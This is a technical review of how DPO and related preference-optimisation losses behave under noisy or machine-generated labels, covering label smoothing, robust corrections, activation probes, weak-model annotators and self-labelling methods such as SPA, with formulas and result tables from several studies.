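$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This lowers the weight of every pair to $\sigma(-\text{margin}) - \varepsilon$. The weight reaches zero when the margin is $\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Above that margin the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) prove in *Would I Lie To You?* that a loss of the same form converges to this margin.

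Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If each label is wrong with probability exactly $\varepsilon$, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on the true labels. The gradient weight on each pair becomes $\sigma(-\text{margin}) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is larger than in plain DPO, even for mislabelled pairs. At an error rate of 40%, the added term is 2. If the model favours the correct response by a margin of 0.5, the right labels contribute $0.6 \times 2.38$ and the wrong ones contribute $0.4 \times 2.62$ in the opposite direction. The difference is 0.38, the same as plain DPO would give with perfect labels.

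The correction removes the bias but not the noise. Under simplifying assumptions about the model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many at a 40% error rate. This matches the earlier calculation for random mistakes. rDPO is also risky for a model that can memorise single pairs, because the loss on a pair falls without limit as its margin grows, and the gradient pushing the margin up never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

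Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a squared one. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5. Multiplying this gap by $\beta$ gives a margin of 0.5, which is the same for every $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ therefore means a smaller target gap, which keeps the model near its reference.

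Both cDPO and rDPO assume one error rate for all pairs, and rDPO needs the true rate for its correction to be exact. IPO doesn't assume an error rate or use the Bradley–Terry model, but it can't detect wrong labels. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the target, whereas the weight in DPO's gradient never exceeds 1, so a label that contradicts a confident model can disturb IPO more.

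The next table gives the margin at which each method settles for a group of similar pairs, derived from the balancing argument. We assume that one answer is always better, that the annotator errs at random, and that $\varepsilon$ is set to the true error rate.

| Loss | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| IPO | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
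| rDPO | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Random label errors already shrink the margin under plain DPO, and cDPO's label smoothing shrinks it again. By this reasoning, smoothing should make a model trained on noisy labels less confident without making it more accurate.

### Flipping labels on purpose

*ROPO* (2024) puts the error rate of real preference data at 20 to 40% and cites a finding that a 10% increase in errors can cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

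Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and used a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, trained on 10,000 of them, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, DPO trained on clean labels reached an average reward of 0.99. Plain DPO trained on the flipped labels reached 0.88, after dipping to 0.72 at step 400. cDPO reached 0.83 and IPO 0.82, both worse than making no correction, while rDPO reached 0.99, matching DPO on clean labels. By the formula above, 10,000 pairs with 40% errors are equivalent to 400 clean ones, which is evidently enough for this task. On harder tasks, rDPO would be less able to make up for the wrong labels.

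Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) ran a larger test with Llama-2-7B in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They flipped 20, 30 or 40% of the labels in two human-labelled datasets, one of Reddit summaries and the other of dialogue (HH-RLHF), and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the same flipped labels. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. The table gives each model's wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons.

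| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −42 | −29 | −13 | −34 | −23 | −11 |
| cDPO | −22 | −24 | −15 | −21 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +41 | +25 | +33 | +22 |
| Fixed weights | +44 | +53 | +37 | +45 | +49 | +20 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +53 | +50 | +45 | +61 | +24 |

The order of the first three methods matches their settling margins. IPO's deficit also narrows as errors increase, which fits with plain DPO settling at smaller margins too. However, all the methods used $\beta = 0.1$, and a smaller $\beta$ would have let cDPO and IPO move further from the reference and might have closed some of the gap. Since the comparisons begin at 20% flipped labels, they can't show how much of rDPO's lead comes from cancelling errors and how much from pushing every margin further.

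In PACMR-DPO, Qu and colleagues' own method, a small network weights each pair based on the implicit rewards of its two answers. To train the network without gold labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and reward the network when the language model's confident judgements stay the same after the rewording. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave correctly labelled pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated the two groups.

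The "fixed weights" row uses no network. It multiplies each pair's loss by $\sigma(\text{margin})$, which counteracts the extra weight DPO gives to pairs whose labels the model disagrees with. The combined weight is largest at a margin of 0 and falls on either side. This rule gave most of the gain in nearly every setting. Qu and colleagues also trained the network on a few hundred pairs whose labels three language models had checked, and that version did about as well as the one without checked labels.

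### Turning suspicious labels around

*PLC-DPO* reverses labels during training. It compares each pair's margin with a running average. A margin far above the average counts as evidence that the label is right, one far below as evidence that it is wrong, and one near the average as evidence of a possible tie. The loss mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and a term that discourages large margins, in proportions set by this evidence. Training starts with plain DPO because early margins carry little information. In an ablation on UltraFeedback's original labels, removing the option to swap reduced the average win rate against DPO over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%. Only reducing the weight of doubtful pairs gave 53.4%.

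The results below are for the comparison with plain DPO on the same labels, using Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. Win rates are averages over three chat benchmarks. ROPO is a rival method that combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering.

| Training data | Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Nectar | ROPO | 25.9% | 56.5% | 69.3% |
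| ORPO-mix | PLC-DPO | 50.9% | 60.5% | 69.5% |
| ORPO-mix | ROPO | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.7% |

The protection is worth little when the labels are good, and with ROPO on Nectar it did a lot of harm.

The UltraFeedback experiment compared PLC-DPO with DPO trained on the original labels. Using the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, PLC-DPO won 66.9% of the time with 5% of its labels flipped, 65.6% with 10%, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. It also won 66.9% with no labels flipped, which means much of its lead is unrelated to the injected errors. Part of the lead may come from errors in the original labels, since a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of those labels on held-out pairs.

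These win rates come from only the 80 prompts of the Vicuna set. When *PLC-DPO* repeated plain DPO on clean labels with three random seeds, the models won an average of 41.3% against one fixed DPO model on those prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Differences of five points between methods therefore mean little. The paper also lists a baseline called rDPO, whose win rate fell to 26.9% when 30% of labels were flipped, but it cites a 2024 paper on answer length by Park and colleagues for that method. It may be a different method with a similar name, so the result isn't evidence against the correction of Chowdhury and colleagues.

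None of the 2026 comparisons tests plain DPO trained on flipped labels against plain DPO trained on clean ones. Of the experiments here, only the film-review one measures how much label errors hurt plain DPO, finding a drop from 0.99 to 0.88 when 40% of labels are flipped. At 20% and 30%, the evidence shows only how much better other losses perform than plain DPO.

### Mistakes the model can learn

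Pseudo-label errors are rarely random. The earlier annotator, which is right on 80% of pairs and always errs towards the longer answer, might make all its mistakes in one difficult quarter of the pairs, where it would be wrong 80% of the time. A developer using rDPO would set $\varepsilon = 0.2$. On the difficult quarter, plain DPO settles at a margin of −1.39, a moderate preference for the worse answer. cDPO settles at −0.75 and IPO at −0.30. With rDPO the margin has no lower limit, because the correction treats the 20% of labels that are right as random mistakes and cancels them out. So rDPO, which did best of the three against random flips, does the most damage here, while cDPO and IPO reduce the harm but still favour the worse answer.

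Methods that rely on the model's disagreement with the labels have a related problem. When labels are flipped at random, the model learns the true pattern from the majority of similar pairs and disagrees with the wrong labels. But if the annotator makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, the model learns the mistake, and its margins favour the wrong labels. Qu and colleagues' theory allows error rates to vary from pair to pair, but the ideal weights depend on the true preferences, which the developer doesn't have.

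*PLC-DPO* contains a partial test of this. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the method's suspicion score ranked a flipped pair above an untouched one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When hard pairs were flipped instead, the figure was 29% with 5% of labels flipped, 37% with 10%, 49% with 20% and 59% with 30%. At the lower rates, the method tended to score untouched pairs as more suspicious than flipped ones. Some untouched labels in UltraFeedback are probably wrong too, so these figures are less exact, but the contrast with random flips is large. The paper's limitations section says that margins can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

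Chowdhury and colleagues also tried their loss on HH-RLHF with the crowdworkers' labels left as they were. They didn't know the error rate, so they tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on test pairs. With Llama-2-7B, DPO improved the win rate over the SFT model by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. With GPT-2 Large, the improvements were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. So rDPO can help with real human labels, but much less than it did in the film-review experiment. These labels are also an easier case than most pseudo-labels, because a crowd of workers makes more varied mistakes than a single judge model.

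## Chat preferences labelled by a small trained annotator

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a small classifier on 500 gold labels, but it lost its advantage over gold-label DPO once the latter had around 1,000 labels. Two other studies trained small language models on thousands of human labels and reported that their pseudo-labels matched or beat human ones. All three studies used HH-RLHF, and their trained annotators agreed with the dataset's crowdworkers about equally often, so neither the dataset nor the agreement rate obviously explains the different results.

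### Reading preferences from activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Galatolo and Beloucif found that chosen and rejected answers produce somewhat different activations, even in models that have had no preference training. The two groups overlap heavily, but their averages differ, and the difference disappears when the labels are shuffled. Their method has four steps:

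1. Run 500 gold-labelled pairs through the model and record the activations at the last token of each answer, in the three layers after the middle one.
2. Train a linear probe to predict from these activations, $h$, whether an answer was the chosen one. The probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with one weight per activation, and training takes under a minute on one GPU.
3. Score both answers in each of 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and mark the one with the higher $p$ as chosen.
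4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO or another preference loss.

The experiments used five base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each first given SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct judged the trained models' answers to 500 prompts. The next table shows label accuracy for the probe, for a classifier fine-tuned on the same 500 labels, and for a prompted judge that needs no gold labels.

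| Annotator | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Probe, Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 79.0% | 60.2% |
| Probe, Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Qwen 3 0.6B | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Prompted judge, Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

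The probe did best on HH-RLHF, where no judge did better than chance, and on models too small to judge. On the other two datasets, asking the 14-billion-parameter model directly gave more accurate labels than any of these probes. GPT-4 supplied the gold labels for both, which may be why another capable language model could reproduce them.

### The measured crossover

The table gives the results of Galatolo and Beloucif's search for the crossover point on HH-RLHF. Each figure is the probe-labelled model's wins minus its losses against gold-label DPO, as a percentage of all comparisons.

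| Base model | 500 gold | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 | −34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 | −43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 | −27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 | −37 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 | −46 |

With equal budgets, the probe won on four of the five models, though on Gemma only by 38.0% to 37.6%. With 500 prompts, the standard error of these differences is about 4 points, so only the leads of 18 and 11 points are clear. With 1,000 gold labels, none of the differences is clear, and with 2,500 or more, training on gold labels leads on every model.

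Galatolo and Beloucif put the crossover between 1,000 and 2,500 gold labels for every model, but gold labels already led at 1,000 for Gemma. Interpolating between the budgets on a logarithmic scale gives a crossover of about 520 gold labels for Gemma, 1,060 for Qwen 3 0.6B, and 1,230 to 1,340 for the other three.

The earlier rule for random mistakes, $N(2q-1)^2$, predicts 1,190 for Qwen 3 0.6B, 1,340 for Gemma and 2,650 for Llama 3.2 3B. All three are the right order of magnitude but higher than the measured values, which would make sense if some of the probe's mistakes are biased in one direction. The predictions are also sensitive to label accuracy, because the rule squares $2q-1$, which is small. If Gemma's label accuracy were two percentage points lower or higher, its prediction would be about 770 or 2,080.

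A control with random labels makes the equal-budget result harder to interpret. On HH-RLHF, DPO on 50,000 probe-labelled pairs beat DPO on 50,000 randomly labelled pairs by only 3 to 7 points on four models, and lost by 3 on the smallest, but the probe-labelled models beat the SFT models they started from by 10 to 52 points. Win rates don't have to be consistent across opponents, but much of the improvement over SFT seems to have come from training on 50,000 pairs, whatever their labels. Nobody compared the random labels with 500 gold ones, so part of the probe's lead at equal budgets could also come from the larger number of pairs.

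### Other losses and datasets

Galatolo and Beloucif repeated the experiment with IPO and two other loss functions. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops the reference model and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The next table gives wins minus losses for the probe-labelled models, averaged over the five base models, against models trained with the same loss function on up to 50,000 pairs with either gold or random labels.

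| Loss | Gold: HH-RLHF | Gold: Nectar | Gold: UltraFeedback | Random: HH-RLHF | Random: Nectar | Random: UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −37 | −49 | −41 | +3 | +13 | +1 |
| IPO | +23 | +14 | −3 | +9 | −60 | −62 |
| CPO | −22 | −31 | −21 | +6 | +13 | +5 |
| KTO | −15 | −18 | −49 | +47 | +67 | +41 |

With DPO, the probe's labels did worst against gold labels on Nectar, even though they were most accurate there. Nectar's gold labels are probably more consistent than HH-RLHF's, so a model learns more from 50,000 of them. The probe's mistakes on Nectar also tended to be on pairs whose answers differed in length, so some were probably systematic.

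Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO is the loss function most robust to noisy labels. Their HH-RLHF result with Qwen 3 14B seems to support this, since the probe-labelled model beat the gold-labelled one 84.6% to 14.0%. But IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels in all ten settings on Nectar and UltraFeedback, and in two of five on HH-RLHF. This casts doubt on the conclusion, because a loss function that makes good use of noisy labels shouldn't do worse with them than with random ones.

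More likely, IPO damaged the models at these settings, and damaged them more when the labels were more consistent. Random labels give no consistent training signal, so they leave a model near its starting point. Probe labels move it further, and gold labels further still. Galatolo and Beloucif noticed that the smallest model produced broken text more often under IPO with gold labels than with probe labels. In some IPO comparisons the judge also declared ties on about three-quarters of the prompts, which could happen if both answers were useless. DPO was the only loss whose probe-labelled models beat the SFT model for all five base models on HH-RLHF. Under DPO, probe labels did much worse than gold labels partly because gold-label DPO worked so well.

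Label smoothing reduced that deficit on Qwen 3 0.6B:

| Smoothing | Probe wins | Probe loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 57.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| 0.4 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 42.6% |

Most of the losses became ties rather than wins. Galatolo and Beloucif don't say whether they also smoothed the gold-label model. If they did, both models would have stayed closer to their shared starting point, which by itself produces ties. Qu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with smoothing than with plain DPO, but Galatolo and Beloucif's model was much smaller and prone to broken output when trained with DPO on probe labels. Smoothing may have helped mainly by limiting how far it moved from its starting point.

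A small human evaluation of 250 answer pairs across six comparisons supported the DPO results. People preferred gold-label DPO to the probe-labelled version about 61% to 22% on Gemma and 65% to 21% on Llama 3.2 3B. But with IPO on Llama, they preferred the probe-labelled model 76.2% to 19.0%, while the automatic judge preferred the gold-labelled one 44.8% to 34.4%. This contradicts the claim that people and the judge agreed in direction on all six comparisons.

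The probe may be most useful for groups whose tastes differ from those AI developers usually train for. On PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators from many countries, chosen and rejected answers gave distinct activations in pretrained models, but the distinction shrank or vanished in the publicly released aligned versions. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24, used it to label about 27,000 pairs, and compared models trained on those pairs with models trained on all of the group's own labels. The models trained on the probe's labels wrote answers more similar to the group's preferred ones in six of eight settings, but both exceptions used DPO. They measured similarity between text embeddings, which captures style better than quality.

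### Small language models as annotators

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a language model with only 125 million parameters, as the annotator. They cut HH-RLHF to 100,000 pairs and trained OPT-125M on half of them with SFT and then DPO. They used its implicit rewards to label the other half. They then trained larger models on that second half, with either these labels or the human ones, and scored the models' answers with a separate reward model.

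| Model trained | Small-model labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

This setup saves no human labels, since the annotator needed 50,000 of them. A better test of whether an annotator can save labels gave it only a sixteenth of the human labels, about 6,250. OPT-1.3B then scored 4.31 with the annotator's labels on the remaining pairs, about 94,000, against 4.37 with human labels on the same pairs. Oddly, the model trained on human labels had scored higher (4.63) with about half as many pairs, so extra human labels weren't raising this score anyway.

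The lead of small-model labels over human labels is also less certain than it appears in the table. It is fairer to say that they match human labels than that they beat them. Over five random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with small-model labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, models trained on the two kinds of label did about equally well.

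The more informative experiments tested the effect of the annotator's mistakes. OPT-125M agreed with the crowdworkers on 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li flipped human labels at random to make a second set with the same agreement, and OPT-1.3B scored only 3.91 when trained on it, nearly a point less than with the annotator's labels. They also trained the model only on pairs where the annotator and the crowdworkers disagreed. It scored 4.01 with the annotator's choices, well above the untrained model's 2.2, but only 1.53 when trained on randomly chosen pairs with every human label flipped.

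The annotator's disagreements with the human labels carried useful information. In 44.3% of them, the reward model scored the annotator's choice above the human's. Most of the disagreements were also on pairs whose answers were close in quality, where a wrong label does less harm.

### Weighting pairs by confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extended this approach. They replace the small model's output layer with one that gives each answer a single score $s(x,y)$, and train the whole model on the gold labels with a Bradley–Terry loss. The higher-scoring answer in each unlabelled pair becomes the chosen one, and the pair gets the weight

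$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big) - 1$$

Confidence-weighted DPO multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $C$. A score difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

If the annotator's confidence is accurate, $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability $q$ that the label is right, and $C$ equals $2q-1$, the factor by which random mistakes shrink the average gradient. This formula is a good choice because weighting each pair by that factor gives the best signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training. If the annotator is right on 80% of the easy half of 50,000 pairs and guesses on the rest, its unweighted labels are worth 4,500 gold labels by the earlier rule. Weighting raises this to 9,000 because the guesses no longer add noise.

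Afzali and colleagues used OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B as annotators to train models with up to 14 billion parameters. They normally gave the annotator 30% of the human labels and trained the larger model on the other 70% of pairs. Their main measure is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than an SFT model's. The table compares their method with DPO on all the human labels.

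| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| HH-RLHF, both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The headline result, that 20% of the human labels are enough to beat DPO on 100%, is best read as a tie. The two scores on HH-RLHF were 70.3% and 69.7%, each from a single run, and scores vary between experiments by much more than that 0.6-point gap. With what appears to be the same setup, DPO with human labels on HH-RLHF gave OPT-1.3B 71.5% in a comparison of model sizes and 64.4% in an experiment on confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B the two figures are 71.1% and 61.8%.

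Averaged over three datasets, the weighted method beat human labels on the same pairs by about 2 to 6 points with DPO, IPO and rDPO, for both OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. It also scored higher in all six averages when GPT-4 was the judge, for example 83.1% against 77.8% with DPO on Qwen2.5-14B.

The annotator works only on answers like those it trained on. Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write new answers during training and used the small annotator to label them. Qwen2.5-3B then scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when an off-the-shelf reward model did the labelling.

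### Why the studies disagree

In the probe study, DPO on gold labels outperforms training on pseudo-labels from 2,500 gold labels upwards. Twenty per cent of HH-RLHF is at least 14,000 labels, yet Afzali and colleagues found that using them to train an annotator worked better than running DPO on them directly. Label accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because it was similar across the studies. Afzali and colleagues' annotators matched about 60 to 64% of the human labels on HH-RLHF, the one in Tao and Li matched 60.6%, and the probes matched 58 to 62%.

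Noise in the gold labels is one possible explanation. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had six public reward models vote on each pair and trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the resulting data. On HH-RLHF, removing the pairs where most of the models disagreed with the human label raised the average reward from 6.0 to 7.3, and reversing those labels raised it to 7.0. On three other datasets, including UltraFeedback, reversing the disputed labels lowered the reward. This suggests that many HH-RLHF labels are wrong, although the scores came from another reward model, which may favour the same responses as the six that voted.

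Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement allows a rough estimate of label accuracy. If two raters are equally good and err independently, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time. An annotator that matches such labels 64% of the time would be right about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers, so its labels could do as well as theirs.

By the same reasoning, the 50,000 labels from the Llama 3.2 3B probe should be worth nearly 40,000 human labels, but the measured crossover was about 1,260. The difference may come from how the annotators were trained. A probe with thousands of weights trained on only 500 examples will pick up accidental patterns and apply them to every pair it labels. The resulting mistakes are systematic, and the model in training can learn them easily because they are a simple function of its own activations. An annotator trained on 14,000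 labels should pick up far fewer of these patterns.

More training data may also explain why confidence was useful in one study and not the other. Galatolo and Beloucif found that their probe was better at comparing answers than at judging them one at a time, and that discarding its least confident labels barely improved accuracy. In the experiment by Afzali and colleagues, keeping only the most confident 30% of labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HH-RLHF from 63.2% to 71.3%. Afzali and colleagues never applied the same weights to the human labels, so part of the gain may come from concentrating on clear-cut pairs, which a developer with gold labels could do too. They also trained for five passes over the data, compared with one in the probe study, which gives a model more chance to memorise wrong human labels.

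The remaining difference is the evaluator, and it is probably important. Afzali and colleagues also tested Tao and Li's type of annotator, which matched only about 52% of the human labels on HH-RLHF in their tests. Yet Qwen2.5-14B scored 81.4% with its labels and 78.8% with human ones. If training on labels that agree with the crowdworkers' at close to chance doesn't lower the score, the score can't be measuring how well a model learned the crowdworkers' preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif's judge compared the pseudo-labelled and gold-labelled models directly, and it consistently favoured DPO on the larger gold sets. That comparison is more relevant for a developer who wants the preferences of a particular group of people, though a judge drawn from the group would be better still.

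## Chat preferences labelled by the model being trained

When the model being trained labels its own data, the labels contain nothing about people's preferences that it hasn't already learned. A separately trained annotator at least makes some different mistakes. Yet in *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with 2,000 gold labels and trained a model that scored higher on a standard chat benchmark than a similar one trained by DPO on about 60,000. Part of that gain came from using new prompts and fresh answers, regardless of who or what labelled them. In a second method, SSPO, nearly all of the gain came from imitating good text.

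### Self-training a reward model

In self-training, which is much older than DPO, a model learns from a few gold labels, labels the rest of the data, and trains again on its own labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to reward models and called the method SSRM. The model reads a prompt with two answers and gives the probability that each is better. In each round it labels all the unlabelled pairs, keeps those where its confidence is at least 0.8, and trains on them together with the gold pairs. The paper points out that the filter is essential, because a model retrained on all its own labels would perform just as it did before.

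The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 preference pairs.

| Model | Gold labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All labels gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first two rounds of self-training, and training on gold labels for the whole dataset still gave better results. He and colleagues also used the 2-billion-parameter reward model to label data for DPO. A pretrained Gemma 2B scored 1.41 out of 10 on MT-Bench before DPO. After DPO, it scored 1.76 with labels from the reward model before self-training and 2.29 with labels from the self-trained reward model. They warn that a reward model with too few gold labels may produce poor pseudo-labels at first and carry those errors into later rounds.

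### Labelling by implicit reward

SPA, the method of Kim and colleagues, needs no reward model, because a model trained with DPO already gives every answer an implicit reward. It works as follows:

1. Train the SFT model with DPO on a small set of gold pairs, called the seed.
2. Sample two answers from the current model to each of a set of new prompts.
3. Mark the answer with the higher implicit reward as chosen.
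4. Train the current model on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with new prompts.

In round $i$, the model from the previous round, $\pi_{i-1}$, gives the probability that $y_1$ is better:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{i-1}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big)$$

If this is above 0.5, $y_1$ becomes the chosen answer.

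The labels come from comparing the current model with the original SFT model, but the DPO step uses the model from the start of the round as its reference. Every margin therefore starts the round at 0, and every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half, including pairs the model already ranks as labelled. As a result, training a model on its own labels can still change it.

In an idealised version of SPA, labels are drawn with the probabilities in the formula and each round of training reaches its optimum. By the exact solution behind DPO, the first round would then double every answer's log-ratio to the SFT model (apart from a constant for each prompt), and the second would double it again. DPO on the seed alone would give the same two models if $\beta$ were reduced to a half and then a quarter of its original value. If training on the seed had made answers with a certain opening phrase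 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers, they would be 7.4 times as likely after one round, 55 times after two and nearly 3,000 times after three.

Real training stops well before this point, but self-labelling still strengthens whatever the model learned from the seed data, including mistakes, and spreads it to new prompts. Kim and colleagues used the same $\beta$ for the seed and later rounds in their main experiment, so training on the seed data alone with a smaller $\beta$ might have achieved some of the gain.

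SPA also tries to correct likely errors. It smooths the labels of the 10% of pairs where confidence in the label is lowest, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as cDPO does for every pair. The model's own confidence is a poor check on labels it made itself, so SPA estimates the confidence of a more strongly trained model by moving the current model's token scores further from the reference model's.

### Two thousand gold labels against sixty thousand

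The main experiment trained Mistral 7B, starting with a seed of 2,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and using 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts in the three rounds. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the evaluated model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers. Its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the advantage of longer answers.

| Training | Gold pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
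|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 901 |
| DPO on the seed | 2,000 | 9.0% | 7.7% | 1,802 |
| DPO on all gold pairs | about 60,000 | 11.8% | 10.0% | 1,552 |
| SPA, round 1 | 2,000 | 11.9% | 13.0% | 2,150 |
| SPA, round 2 | 2,000 | 16.2% | 19.9% | 2,749 |
| SPA, round 3 | 2,000 | 15.4% | 21.1% | not given |

Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the seed dataset. After two rounds, SPA's length-controlled win rate was 10.4% with about 500 gold pairs and 18.5% with about 6,000, while DPO on the same seed data scored 7.9% and 11.4%. There is no sign that DPO overtakes SPA within this range.

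Gold-label DPO was limited by the answers it trained on, though. Going from 6,000 gold pairs to 60,000 raised its score by only 0.4 points, so labelling more of UltraFeedback's answers had almost stopped helping. Other models had written those answers, whereas SPA trained on fresh answers of its own. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-4, the source of UltraFeedback's gold labels, rate the same fresh answers.

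A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Kim and colleagues took the model from round 1 and ran round 2 with four kinds of label. The round 1 model scored 10.6% in this experiment because they had left out the error correction. PairRM is a small reward model trained on about 500,000 preference pairs.

| Source of the labels in round 2 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
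|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current model alone | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| PairRM | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Implicit reward against the previous model | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Implicit reward against the SFT model | 15.1% | 19.6% |

The weakest labels gave about half of the 4.5-point gain. That half could come from the 20,000 extra prompts and the fresh answers, which all four runs shared, though the experiment can't separate the two. It also had no run with random labels, which accounted for much of the improvement over SFT in Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments. SPA's labels beat PairRM's by 1.5 points with length control and 5.9 without it, so SPA's labels probably favoured longer answers more. Error correction added only 1.0 point to the length-controlled score over all three rounds. After two rounds, that score varied from 13.8% to 16.4% depending on which 2,000 gold pairs formed the seed.

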